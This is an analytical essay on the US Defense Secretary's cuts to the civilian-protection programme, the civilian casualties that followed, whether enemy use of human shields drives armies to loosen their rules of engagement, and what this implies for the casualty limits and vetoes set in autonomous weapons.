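Early in 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut 65% of the civilian-protection programme's staff, keep only one small office, or end the programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine chose the smallest cut, while two asked to keep everything. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, wrote that the work had made its forces "more lethal" and that cuts would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target. The Army's civilian leadership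 called the programme redundant.

Hegseth cut the civilian-protection staff from a little under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it kept only one. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the administration also widened the categories of targets and let lower-ranking officials authorise lethal force.

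Current and former officials told ProPublica, in a report carried by Defense One, that Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He said much the same in public. In a September 2025 speech to generals and admirals, quoted in Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, he promised to "untie the hands of our warfighters" and complained of "politically correct" rules. In that passage he complained about the culture of his own department and did not mention enemies who hide behind civilians. He may have assumed that enemies benefit from the rules, but a rule can slow an army down without any opponent setting out to abuse it.

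### Casualties since the cuts

The Pentagon accepts that its air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians and wounded 243. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) cites the Yemen Data Project's count of at least 238 dead and 467 injured. One strike on a migrant detention centre killed 68 people. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the official total for 2025 excludes everyone killed in the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Intercept reports that those strikes killed more than 120 people that year.

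On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to early reports on the investigation, the cause was out-of-date intelligence. The staff who had left had been responsible for checking such intelligence, so the cuts may have contributed, but no published finding establishes this. If old intelligence was the cause, US forces misidentified the building rather than deciding to accept the deaths of human shields.

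The cuts also make the casualty figures less reliable, because an army that loosens its rules and dismisses the people who count the dead can report a low count even as more civilians die. The Army stopped funding a database for reports of civilian harm, and 15 attacks in Yemen were still under review in August 2026. In May, Central Command's chief told Congress that he had one active investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions against Iran. Fadel and Bowman's sources thought scores of incidents deserved at least an initial review, though many of those were probably Israeli strikes.

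Hegseth rejects the charge of indifference. He told Congress in May 2026 that no country takes more measures than the United States to minimise civilian harm, according to testimony quoted by Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties.

Commanders may regain some of their staff. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff who would investigate harm, report to Congress and pay victims. Commanders supported the proposal, but Hegseth had not signed it by the end of August. In September, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the group that met (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

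The effect of the cuts on American losses is unclear. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the commands warned the inspector general that losing the specialists would increase the danger to US personnel as well as civilians. They expected wasted munitions, longer wars and more material for enemy propaganda.

### Coming first, being cited and being the cause

| Change | Did opponents already hide among civilians? | Did officials cite this as a reason? | Likeliest main cause |
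|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2009: stricter | Yes | Yes, for tightening | Fear of losing Afghan support |
| Afghanistan, 2010: mixed | Yes | Not in the main explanation | Over-cautious troops |
| Afghanistan, 2017: looser | Yes | Not in the main explanation | A new government that wanted to fight faster |
| Mosul, 2016: quicker approval | Yes | No, they cited speed | Slow progress and heavy Iraqi losses |
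| Israel, October 2023: looser | Yes | Yes, as one of three reasons | The attack of 7 October |
| United States, 2025: looser | In some places | No, they cited lethality | A new defence secretary's priorities |

Exploitation came before the change in nearly every row, including the one in which the rules became stricter, so it can't explain on its own why some armies loosened their rules and others did not. The Taliban hid among villagers in 2009, 2010 and 2017, and American commanders responded differently each time. The person in charge or the strategy had changed in each case.

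Exploitation may still have contributed to looser rules. A government that wants them for another reason will find them easier to defend if the enemy hides in hospitals. An army can also cite human shields after a strike that killed civilians, as US officials did after Farah, without having changed any rule because of shielding.

Officials' stated reasons are imperfect evidence too. Some officials may keep quiet about a change forced by the enemy's use of shields, because announcing it would tell other enemies that shields work. Others may exaggerate the role of shields, because blaming the enemy makes civilian deaths look less like their own fault. The public cases are probably not typical, since rules of engagement are mostly classified and reporters tend to hear about changes that go badly.

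None of the six cases shows that loosening the rules reduced shielding, the effect supporters predict. Smith's reply in 2009 is slight evidence against their theory, because he said insurgents were already using villagers as cover before the stricter directive. But he gave no figures, and insurgents may have done this more often after the directive.

### What carries over to a machine

Much of the pressure to loosen these rules came from soldiers in danger. Every version of the Afghan directive let troops defend themselves, and the Mosul change was meant to help Iraqis under fire. A drone operating alone has no crew to protect, so its army can accept a stricter veto. The same pressure would apply if the drone were supporting infantry, whose lives might depend on whether it fired.

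The main reason for restraint in Afghanistan may not apply to a war between states either. Felter and Shapiro argue that killing civilians does military harm in a counterinsurgency, where troops need the population's help, but has little effect on who wins a conventional war between states. If two states fought along a front with autonomous weapons, their commanders might not argue, as McChrystal did, that restraint wins the war. The states would still have a legal reason for restraint, and their allies' opinion might give them another.

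Rules for human soldiers also change as they pass down the ranks. Just Security cites a former military lawyer's estimate that as many as nine levels of command add detail to the American standing rules before they reach a soldier's pocket card. In Afghanistan, some of those levels added caution that McChrystal had not ordered. A limit set in software does not change in this way. If an army raised the permitted deaths per strike from five to 20, some officers might still refuse attacks likely to kill more than eight people, but a machine with the new limit would always accept an attack likely to kill 19. The reported Israeli limits are the closest human equivalent to a software limit, and the army seems to have changed them in a day.

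A commander could change a machine's settings even more quickly, without giving a speech or issuing a directive that journalists could obtain. After a week of forged red crosses, engineers might send a new confidence threshold to every drone in a fleet overnight. Two-key permission would slow a change to the ethical governor's law-of-war rules, but both key-holders could be under the same pressure, and neither would have to tell the public. An army could reverse the change just as quickly once the forgeries stopped, and the change would last only if nobody were responsible for checking the settings again.

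The American case shows that an army can change its practice substantially without formally changing a rule. The inspector general found that by April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals to cut the civilian-harm programme, and the law still required the policy. Meanwhile, staff had left, a steering committee had stopped meeting, and one command had largely given up the work within weeks of the first proposals. An army could do something similar with an autonomous weapon by leaving the veto switched on but no longer updating its list of hospitals, and an inspection of the settings would find nothing wrong.

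### Records that would settle the question

To find out whether exploitation causes armed forces to loosen their rules, investigators would need a dated record of every change to a rule or veto, including the old and new settings, who approved the change and the reason given at the time. They would also need the dated reports of suspected exploitation that reached the person who approved it. If those reports began only after the change, exploitation was an excuse. If they rose sharply just before it, exploitation is a plausible cause, though a worsening battle could explain both the rise in reports and the looser rules.

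Comparing units would help to show whether exploitation or something else led them to loosen their settings. Suppose 20 units met many false triggers and 20 met few, in fighting of similar intensity. If 12 units in the first group loosened their settings and four in the second did, exploitation probably mattered. If the numbers were 12 and 11, the loosening had some other cause, perhaps an order from above.

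Investigators could also look at rules that nobody had exploited. If opponents forged red crosses but never faked a surrender, an army responding to exploitation would be expected to relax its rule on emblems and keep its rule on surrender. An army that relaxed both at once probably had some other aim.

To learn how the change affected civilians, investigators would need casualty counts collected in the same way before and after, by people whose jobs did not depend on the commander who made the change. They would also need the number of strikes and the force's own losses for the same periods. The database that the US Army stopped funding would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form across the commands. American law still requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress each year. Congress could also require it to report changes to civilian-protection vetoes,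 in a classified annex if necessary.
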